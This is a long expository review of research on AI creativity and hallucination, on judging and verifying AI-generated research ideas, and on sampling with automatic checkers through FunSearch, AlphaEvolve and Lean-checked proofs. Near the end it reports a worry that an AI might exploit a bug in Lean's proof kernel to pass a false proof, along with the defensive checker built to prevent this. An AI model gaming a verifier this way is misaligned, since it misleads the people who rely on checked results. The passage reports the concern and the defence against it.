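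In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three established methods for reducing hallucination to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For programming, they measured divergent creativity as the share of a solution's techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, they measured it by how rarely the model repeated sequences of words.

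| Method | How it works | Effect on divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. | Mostly rose, by 2% to 8% in typical cases and up to 12.5% |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers | The software subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer from those of the final layer. | Mostly fell, by about 1% to 3% and up to 8% |
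| Retrieval-augmented generation | The software adds relevant documents to the prompt. | No consistent change |

A separate measure, which required programs to be correct and stories to be coherent and meet their constraints, hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that contrasting layers suppresses creativity because early layers carry much of it. Probes of early-layer activations predicted creative programs better than probes of later layers. Amplifying the layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressing those least linked to it raised divergent creativity without lowering the other measure.

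These results weaken the claim that a model can become more reliable only by becoming less creative. They don't refute it, because Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not how much hallucination each method removed from the same outputs. The effects were also small, and the story measure reflects variety of wording more than variety of ideas.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, did score both qualities together. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, contains 100 open problems in ten scientific fields, and language models judge the proposed solutions. An "intelligent hallucination" must score at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles, and has no creative or practical use.

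Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced both intelligent and defective hallucinations in all five models tested. A prompt that relaxed the constraints and encouraged innovation instead raised the share of intelligent hallucinations and lowered the share of defective ones in all six models tested. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and the defective share fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the intelligent share rose from 5.2% to 6.3% and the defective share fell from 8.7% to 4.5%.

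"Intelligent hallucination" is a misleading name, because an answer can meet all three thresholds without containing anything false. For example, a feasible new proposal isn't a hallucination if the model presents it as a proposal. The results suggest that a model can produce more ideas that judges like while making fewer bad errors, but they don't show that false statements are useful. Even the drop in errors was small for GPT-4o, whose defective answers fell only from 13 to 5 in 1,000, and human reviewers checked the classification only after the language models had made it.

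### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Tang and colleagues say that a causal test would require training a model to produce less of one type of hallucination and then measuring any change in its imagination. For example, researchers could train a model to stop making false transfers in analogies and see whether its analogies become duller.

The most direct test would combine the two studies. Researchers would apply Glazer and colleagues' ablations and steering vectors, at several strengths, to models of clearly different ability, then give the models Whiteboard's prompts. People who don't know which answers came from an altered model would rate how novel each idea is, regardless of whether the prompt supports it, and rate that support separately. As a control, researchers would ablate components that matter equally for an unrelated task.

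Both studies would be right about what they measured if permitted and unsupported invention rose and fell together in every model, while the stronger models still did better on both. If some intervention reduced unsupported invention without affecting permitted invention, the trade-off would not be a fixed property of these models, even if some components contribute to both.

A simpler experiment would need no access to the activations. Researchers could draw 100 answers to each prompt from one unaltered model and check whether the answers with the most permitted novelty also contain the most unsupported claims. That would test the link in the random variation between answers that users see.

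## Invented scientific concepts and research ideas: how experts sort them

Whether imaginative models hallucinate more or less than others, someone has to decide which of their new outputs are worth keeping. This is harder for scientific ideas than for facts such as birthdays, which can be checked against records. An invented scientific concept may contradict nothing on record because nobody has studied it yet, and a proposed experiment has no correct answer to compare it with.

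Experts can't identify good concepts by novelty alone, since a fabricated concept can be just as new as a good one. Sorting is even harder when good concepts are rare.

### Why a good filter can pass mostly bad ideas

Suppose a filter passes 80% of good concepts and 10% of bad ones, and that 4.7% of concepts are good. A batch of 1,000 would then contain 47 good concepts and 953 bad ones. The filter would pass about 38 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, so only about 28% of the concepts it passed would be good. The filter rejects most bad concepts, but there are about twenty times as many bad concepts as good ones.

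In general, the share of good items among those that pass is

bg / (bg + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of good items before filtering, g is the share of good items that pass, and f is the share of bad items that pass. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 concepts under different filters.

| Filter | Good concepts passed | Bad concepts passed | Share that is good |
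|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of good and 10% of bad | 38 | 95 | 28% |
| Passes 100% of good and 10% of bad | 47 | 95 | 33% |
| Passes 80% of good and 5% of bad | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| The first filter, then a second one equally accurate | 30 | 10 | 76% |

Recognising every good concept helps much less than rejecting more of the bad ones. Adding a second filter helps most, but the last row assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to pass fluent writing, a well-written fabrication that passes the first will probably pass the second too. Combined checks therefore work best when each examines something different. However, the two filters together discard 17 of the 47 good concepts.

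### Blind ratings of human and model ideas

Experts' opinions are the most common filter for research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, to write one proposal each. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting a model, because researchers could test such an idea within a few months and with little computing power. The writers chose from seven topics, such as social bias, mathematics and factual accuracy. The study matched each human proposal with one on the same topic from software built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

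The software retrieved up to 120 earlier papers on each topic and then generated 4,000 short ideas. It removed near-duplicates, expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament, in which Claude picked the better proposal from each pair. One of the researchers chose a third set of 49 proposals by hand from the same pool. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, including the human ones, in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the generated ones were right half the time.

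Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives their average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by Claude | Model ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
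| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, by about 0.45 standard deviations across individual reviews. The difference was statistically significant whether the researchers analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random review of a model's idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The model's ideas scored lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

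The study compared a typical human idea with a carefully selected model idea. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model's ideas were the few that Claude ranked highest among the thousands it had generated on each topic. This is a fair test of the whole system, but it doesn't show that a single reply from the model would be more novel than a researcher's idea.

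Generating more ideas also brought rapidly diminishing returns. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later generated 500 ideas per topic with the same software and got 138 distinct ones. Generating eight times as many ideas had therefore produced less than one and a half times as many distinct ones.

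The reviewers often disagreed. To measure this, Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of language model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time, and they could see experimental results. The idea reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their ratings of feasibility (0.10).

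### Models as judges of novelty

Few teams can pay experts to read hundreds of proposals per topic, so many systems use a language model as the judge. Si and colleagues tested several such judges on the ideas that experts had rated highest and lowest. Their own Claude ranker did best, with 53.3% accuracy. The reviewer built into the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, had 43.3% accuracy. The test covered at most 74 ideas, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but no judge did much better than guessing. A filter that was right 53.3% of the time on both good and bad concepts would raise the share of good ones only from the assumed 4.7% to 5.3%.

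Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, the same ranker picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. That task may have been easier because the research was already finished, even though the ranker saw the papers rewritten as proposals. ICLR had also published its decisions before Claude's training data ended, so Claude may have seen some of them. Predicting which papers a conference accepted is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge new ideas.

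A newer benchmark, RQ-Bench, tests judges on research questions instead of full proposals. A question such as "Can a model infer X from Y?" doesn't specify a method, so a judge can consider its novelty without guessing whether the method would work. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, built the benchmark from 746 recent computer science papers. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that the papers addressed, based on the gaps in earlier work that their authors set out to fill. Human judges checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed all of them.

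Other models then read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own for each case. Model judges scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and how unobvious they were. The judges gave the generated questions high marks for novelty and preferred them to the authors' questions, especially when they saw both kinds together. But human experts preferred the authors' questions.

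The scoring method exaggerates the judges' preference for the generated questions, because it compares the best of five generated questions with a single one from the authors. If a judge scored every question at random, with no ties, the best of the five would win five times out of six. That advantage can't explain why experts who compared the same questions favoured the authors' questions. Writing style probably doesn't explain it either, since a language model had worded the authors' questions too. But the authors' questions did have an advantage, because they came from published papers among the most cited in their fields.

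The experts found many of the generated questions narrow. Some stayed too close to a single background paper or dataset, and others were only about why an existing method fails. When Sinhahajari and colleagues prompted the model judges to assess narrowness, their answers agreed with the experts' views about which questions were obvious. The judges could apparently detect narrowness but did not factor it into their novelty scores, so more specific criteria may help.

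The models rarely reproduced the questions that the authors had pursued. Sinhahajari and colleagues don't treat this as failure, because the same background can support many good questions. A match with later work would be good evidence that an idea was worth pursuing, if the model had not seen that work in training, but an idea without a match could still be good or bad.

Other research also gives reasons for caution about using language models as judges. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between scores from human reviewers and from language models. The highest correlation for any single criterion was 0.234, for GPT-4o's ratings of a work's contribution. Some models gave the opposite verdict on the same solution when only the wording of the evaluation changed. In a test on creative writing, a filter that required high model ratings for both logic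 and originality rejected all 150 pieces it should have rejected, but also 147 of the 150 it should have kept.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) concludes that model judges reflect people's preferences but can't replace expert judgment. These findings weaken the results from HIC-Bench, because Yang and colleagues relied mainly on language models to decide which scientific proposals were original, valuable and feasible.

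### Old methods under new names

A reviewer who has never seen a method may call it novel even if someone published it years ago. In the rating study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new, so some reviewers did search. Gupta and Pruthi made searching the whole task by asking 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents were copied from earlier work and to find the sources.

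The experts scored 50 documents for similarity to earlier work. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' software, four were example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers that the developers of the AI Scientist had showcased. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to ask whether they agreed.

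| Score | Meaning | Documents the experts gave this score | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each part of the method matches one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Similar to existing methods, but without an exact match | 16 | not checked separately |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 | not checked separately |
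| 1 | Completely new | 2 | not checked separately |

The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including cases whose source authors could not be reached would raise the share to 36%. Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 documents that developers had chosen to showcase, and the other seven were among the 36 new proposals, or 19% of them.

One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed measuring how uncertain a model is by comparing several of its answers. Its method matched the one in *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, step by step. The proposal called its central object a "resonance graph", while the paper used the standard term "weighted adjacency matrix", meaning a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match, which the reviewers in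 the original rating study had missed.

Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but the evidence doesn't require that explanation. A model that learned the method from the paper, or from later descriptions of it, could easily reproduce it in different words when prompted for something novel. Either way, the proposal is valid but not new, so it counts as recall even though it looks like original synthesis.

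The 24% figure has no human baseline, because nobody asked the experts to look for copied methods in human proposals. Researchers also reinvent or borrow existing work without realising it. The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by at least two points. Those researchers could be biased towards higher scores, since people may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time, so they may have missed some sources.

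Automatic checks found far fewer cases. The proposal software's built-in plagiarism filter searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and used Claude to compare each proposal with the ten most relevant results. It removed only about 1% of the proposals. To test such filters under easier conditions, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 published papers as a new proposal.

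| Information available to the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected | GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o may have done better in the last row because it produced the rewritten proposals. Both models were good at recognising copied work when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. In a smaller test, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, detected none of the 36 rewritten proposals. Gupta and Pruthi measured only how often the tools caught copied proposals, not how often they would have wrongly flagged original ones, so we can't tell from their results what share of flagged proposals would be copies.

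### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The strictest check on a research idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to do this with ideas from the rating study, 19 written by people and 24 by the model. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea within them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results.

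Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table compares the ideas' scores before and after the work.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

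The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work and lower on all four afterwards. This reversal is uncertain, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is much better established that the model's scores fell further. Its ideas lost 1.0 points more than human ideas for novelty, 1.8 more for excitement, 1.8 more for effectiveness and 1.3 more for the overall score, and all four differences are significant.

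Chance could explain part of the 1.76-point fall in excitement scores. The 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had first been rated 5.65, slightly above the averages of 5.18 and 5.45 for the two full sets of model ideas. Ideas that happen to get generous scores the first time tend to score lower the second time, but this could explain at most about half a point of the fall.

Changes to the experiments explain little of it either. Six model ideas originally involved recruiting people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of these ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed a reviewer because it included a planned analysis by native speakers of several languages. After the change, a reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the difference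 between the two groups stayed about the same.

A better explanation, based on the reviewers' comments, is that many of them had assumed before the work was done that a method would succeed. One reviewer of an idea for reducing social bias wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments worked, but that there might be no paper if they didn't. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method worked, what resources it needed and how it compared with simpler methods. One model idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Another, "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", required a lot of computing.

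Some proposals also contained factual errors. The model's proposal for "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" included an experiment on a dataset of ethical dilemmas, but according to Si and colleagues the dataset did not exist, so the researcher had to drop the experiment. The proposal for "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" named two real datasets, OpenSubtitles and XNLI, but neither contained the information about speakers that the experiment needed. Searching for the dataset names would have caught only the first error.

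Some model ideas did well. Among the eight examples that Si and colleagues picked at random to publish, the model idea "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" scored 5.0 overall despite its cost, another model idea scored 2.3, and a human idea about making a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous information scored 5.3. On this scale, 6 is just above the standard for a major AI conference, so most ideas from both groups fell short.

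Early ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With only 24 model ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.3, so the ratings may contain some useful information. They are still a weak basis for discarding all but the few highest-rated ideas.

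Both studies cover only ideas about prompting and only one model, which newer ones have long surpassed. A current model might produce better proposals, but an untested idea is just as hard to judge no matter who or what produced it.

### Sorting a new idea step by step

Together, these studies suggest checking an idea in four steps, starting with the cheapest ones. Each step catches failures that the others can miss.

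| Step | Failure it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Search earlier work | A known idea in new words | A copy whose source uses terms the search didn't include |
| Check the facts and citations | Invented sources and false premises | A method that rests on true premises but doesn't work |
| Get blind expert ratings | Obvious, narrow or trivial ideas | An attractive idea that fails in practice |
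| Try it | A method that fails or does no better than a simpler one | A method that works but is already known |

The literature search should use a description of what the idea does rather than its invented name. A search for "resonance graph" would probably not find the paper by Lin and colleagues, but a search for "measuring uncertainty from the similarity of repeated answers" might. A language model can help by restating the method in standard terms and by comparing it with each paper found, which Claude and GPT-4o did well when they had the right source. The search needs an expert in the field, who should assume that an earlier version exists. In mathematics, people have likewise mistaken already published solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős for new ones. Finding no earlier version makes it more likely that the idea is new but can't prove it.

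The second step is to list everything the idea treats as already known, such as a protein's function, an earlier result or the contents of a dataset. Gupta and Pruthi cite a finding by Asai and colleagues that 78% to 90% of the papers cited by models without access to a search tool did not exist. That figure comes from older models, but checking whether a source exists takes only a minute. The checker then has to open the source, because a real paper may not support the claim. XNLI, for example, is a real dataset but lacks the necessary information. Asking the model about each premise several times can expose a confabulation, but not an error the model makes every time.

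For the third step, several experts should rate the idea without knowing its origin, so that they don't favour or penalise it because a model wrote it. Si and colleagues' results suggest using separate scores for novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, because reviewers largely ignored feasibility in their overall scores. RQ-Bench suggests adding a question about whether the idea is too narrow. Ratings predicted results poorly, so it makes more sense to use them to remove clearly defective ideas than to keep only the top few.

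The last step, carrying out an idea, costs far more than the others. A review in the first study took about half an hour and cost $25, while carrying out an idea took about 100 hours and cost roughly $2,700 in pay. Trying all 200 distinct ideas on one topic would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, so the earlier filters are necessary despite their mistakes. In 2025, Si and colleagues considered coding agents too unreliable to do this work. Agents have since become much better at programming, so trying an idea that needs only software should now take much less of an expert's time. Ideas that need patients, animals or laboratory equipment remain expensive to test.

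A small trial can often save most of that effort. A researcher could compare a new prompting method with the simplest reasonable prompt on a few dozen examples before building the full system. "Empathetic Cascading Networks" might well have failed such a trial within a day. However, a small trial will miss modest improvements, and it may fail because of a mistake in the work rather than a flaw in the idea. The researcher should decide in advance how large an improvement would make the idea worth pursuing, and have someone else check the code before rejecting it.

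## Mathematics and program search: sampling with an automatic checker

The researchers recruited by Si and colleagues needed about 100 hours to try out one idea, but a computer can often run a short program and test its output in under a second. At that speed, an automatic checker, a program that accepts or rejects an output without human judgment, can go through thousands of random attempts and keep the few that work. Nobody has to read the failures, so they use only computing time.

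### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. The table gives its value for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

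| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being correct, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, and a reliable checker will find every correct one. Without a checker, a person who picks an answer at random still has only a 0.1% chance of choosing a correct one. Taking the most common answer probably won't help either, because only about five answers will be correct and a popular mistake can easily appear more often.

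Repetition can't help if p is zero, and it adds almost nothing under greedy decoding.

### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which isn't true of attempts that share a starting point. Suppose a model writes a plan before it attempts a solution. One plan in 100 is sound, and attempts based on a sound plan succeed 10% of the time, while attempts based on the other plans always fail. A single attempt from a new plan still succeeds with probability 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds now depends on how many plans they cover.

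| Separate plans | Attempts per plan | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 100 | 39.5% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1% |

Starting again is therefore usually better than continuing the same draft thousands of times.

Averages over many problems can be misleading in a similar way. If a model solves half the problems in a collection with a probability of 0.002 per attempt and can't solve the others at all, its average success rate is also 0.001. But with 5,000 attempts per problem, it will solve only half the collection, and another 5,000 will add almost nothing.

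Separate samples from the same prompt are independent even if the answers look alike. In *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, Jeong (2026) explains that for a given problem, variety matters only through p, the total probability of all acceptable answers. The loss of variety in post-training therefore hurts here if it removes correct solutions and helps if most of what it removes is wrong.

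### Choosing a temperature for many attempts

In 2021, researchers testing Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, found that a temperature of about 0.2 worked best for one attempt and about 0.8 for 100 attempts. The usual explanation is that variety helps more when there are many attempts, but the best temperature can change with the number of attempts only when the software has to use one temperature for a mixture of problems. For a single problem, the temperature that gives each attempt the best chance of success also gives the best chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

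Jeong illustrates this with an invented collection in which half the problems are easy and half are hard. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the success rate on the easy problems from 60% to 30% and raises it on the hard ones from 25% to 40%. With one attempt, a temperature of 0 is best, solving 42.5% of the problems on average, compared with 37.5% at 0.67. With ten attempts, 0.67 is best, solving 99.0%, compared with 97.2% at 0. Ten attempts solve nearly all the easy problems at either setting, so the difference comes mainly from the hard ones. In another invented collection, the best temperature falls as the number of attempts grows, so the Codex pattern doesn't always hold.

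Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz measured the effect on real models in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (November 2026). They gave four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, questions about programming, mathematics and what the characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, up to 4.2, and graded them automatically.

Nearly every question followed one of two patterns as the temperature rose. When greedy decoding gave the right answer, the success rate fell from 100%. When it gave a wrong answer, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell. For some questions in the second group, a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong first choice.

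The best temperature differed between questions, and the ideal mixture of temperatures across attempts beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. But most of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

They explain this by measuring a question's difficulty as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success. With 1,000 attempts, temperature matters mainly for questions with a difficulty between about 300 and 6,000. A model solves much easier questions at almost any sensible temperature and fails on much harder ones at any temperature. The questions in between are best answered at fairly similar temperatures, so a developer can tune one temperature on sample questions for the planned number of attempts. Spreading the attempts evenly over many temperatures works slightly worse,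 but is reasonable for someone who can't do the tuning.

### FunSearch: keeping the best programs

Independent attempts do not build on earlier results. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, feeds its best results back into the model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tested it on problems including the cap set problem.

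A cap set is a collection of points, each a list of n digits from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines wrap around at the edges of the grid, so three points are on a line if the digits in each position are all the same or all different. The card game Set is the version with n = 4, and the largest collection of its 81 cards without a matching triple has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For larger n, finding a big cap set is hard, but a computer can quickly check whether a collection is a cap set and count its points.

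The researchers wrote the checker and most of a program that builds cap sets. This program ranks all the points, then goes down the list and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model had to write only the function that ranks the points. The first version gave every point a score of zero. FunSearch then repeated four steps:

1. The software picks two ranking functions from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
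2. The model writes a new function to follow them.
3. The checker runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces something that isn't a cap set.
4. The software stores the surviving program with its score, the size of the cap set, and the cycle starts again.

The database consists of several separate populations, or "islands". Periodically, the software clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This stops one early success from dominating the search.

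FunSearch used about a million samples from Codey, a programming model that wasn't trained specially for these problems. It matched the largest known cap sets for n = 3 to 7. For n = 8, it found one with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

FunSearch also improved an estimate of how fast the largest cap sets grow. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the nth root of c is its average growth per dimension, and the capacity is the upper limit of this value over all n. Earlier proofs had shown that the capacity is between 2.2180 and 2.756. A program from FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in that program and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The gain was small, but it was the largest in 20 years.

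Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's language model as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Occasional ideas are enough because the search saves small gains. Suppose a record result needs ten separate improvements, and each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the next one. The chance of making all ten in a single attempt is 1 in 10^30. If the checker detects each improvement and the search saves it, finding all ten takes about 10,000 attempts on average. This works only if partial progress raises the score, so FunSearch suits problems with a graded score better than problems where an answer either passes or fails.

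The 512-point cap set is also strong evidence of original synthesis. The previous record was 496 points, so the model couldn't have copied the larger set from published work.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses the same loop with fewer restrictions.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
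| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Samples used | Millions | Thousands |
| Time for one check | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Yes |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

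In most of these runs, the model wrote programs that search for an answer instead of constructing one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model could therefore start a search that covered millions of candidates with little compute.

Stronger models usually gave better suggestions, but they weren't always the best choice. On one fairly simple problem, a model that cost a fifteenth to a thirtieth as much needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added useful variation.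 The checker removed the bad suggestions that would make this variation a nuisance in a chat.

AlphaEvolve can also pass its results to other systems. It found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

Writing the checker can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the unstated requirements and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report needing only a few hours, but many of their problems already came with a clear number to improve.

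Other groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperforms both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two other open systems, on six of nine problems when all three have the same budget. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less certain because it uses published scores instead of new runs under equal conditions.

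### The Riemann hypothesis and Lean

A mathematical proof has no score that rises gradually as the proof improves, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch. A computer can still check a finished proof if someone writes it in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians for checking proofs this way.

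Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of full-time work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how often prime numbers occur. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part exactly one half. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

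*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the collaboration to a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He doesn't mention selecting a proof from many random attempts, so the case is good evidence of how useful a checker is, but it doesn't show how much random sampling contributed.

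Lean's community certified the proof the next day, using four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives the answers. People carefully check Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
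| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's own checker and several others accepted it. |

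Using several checkers matters because any one of them could contain a bug. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He therefore wrote con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was among the programs that approved Alpöge's proof.

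Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, carried out a separate check. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker found no errors in the 1.48 million definitions and results that the theorems use.

These checks show that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why in a way people can follow. Rubinstein has been writing a conventional guide to the proof with AI help. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements without proving them.

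### What people still have to read

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what people intended. The Xena post gives a short example, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

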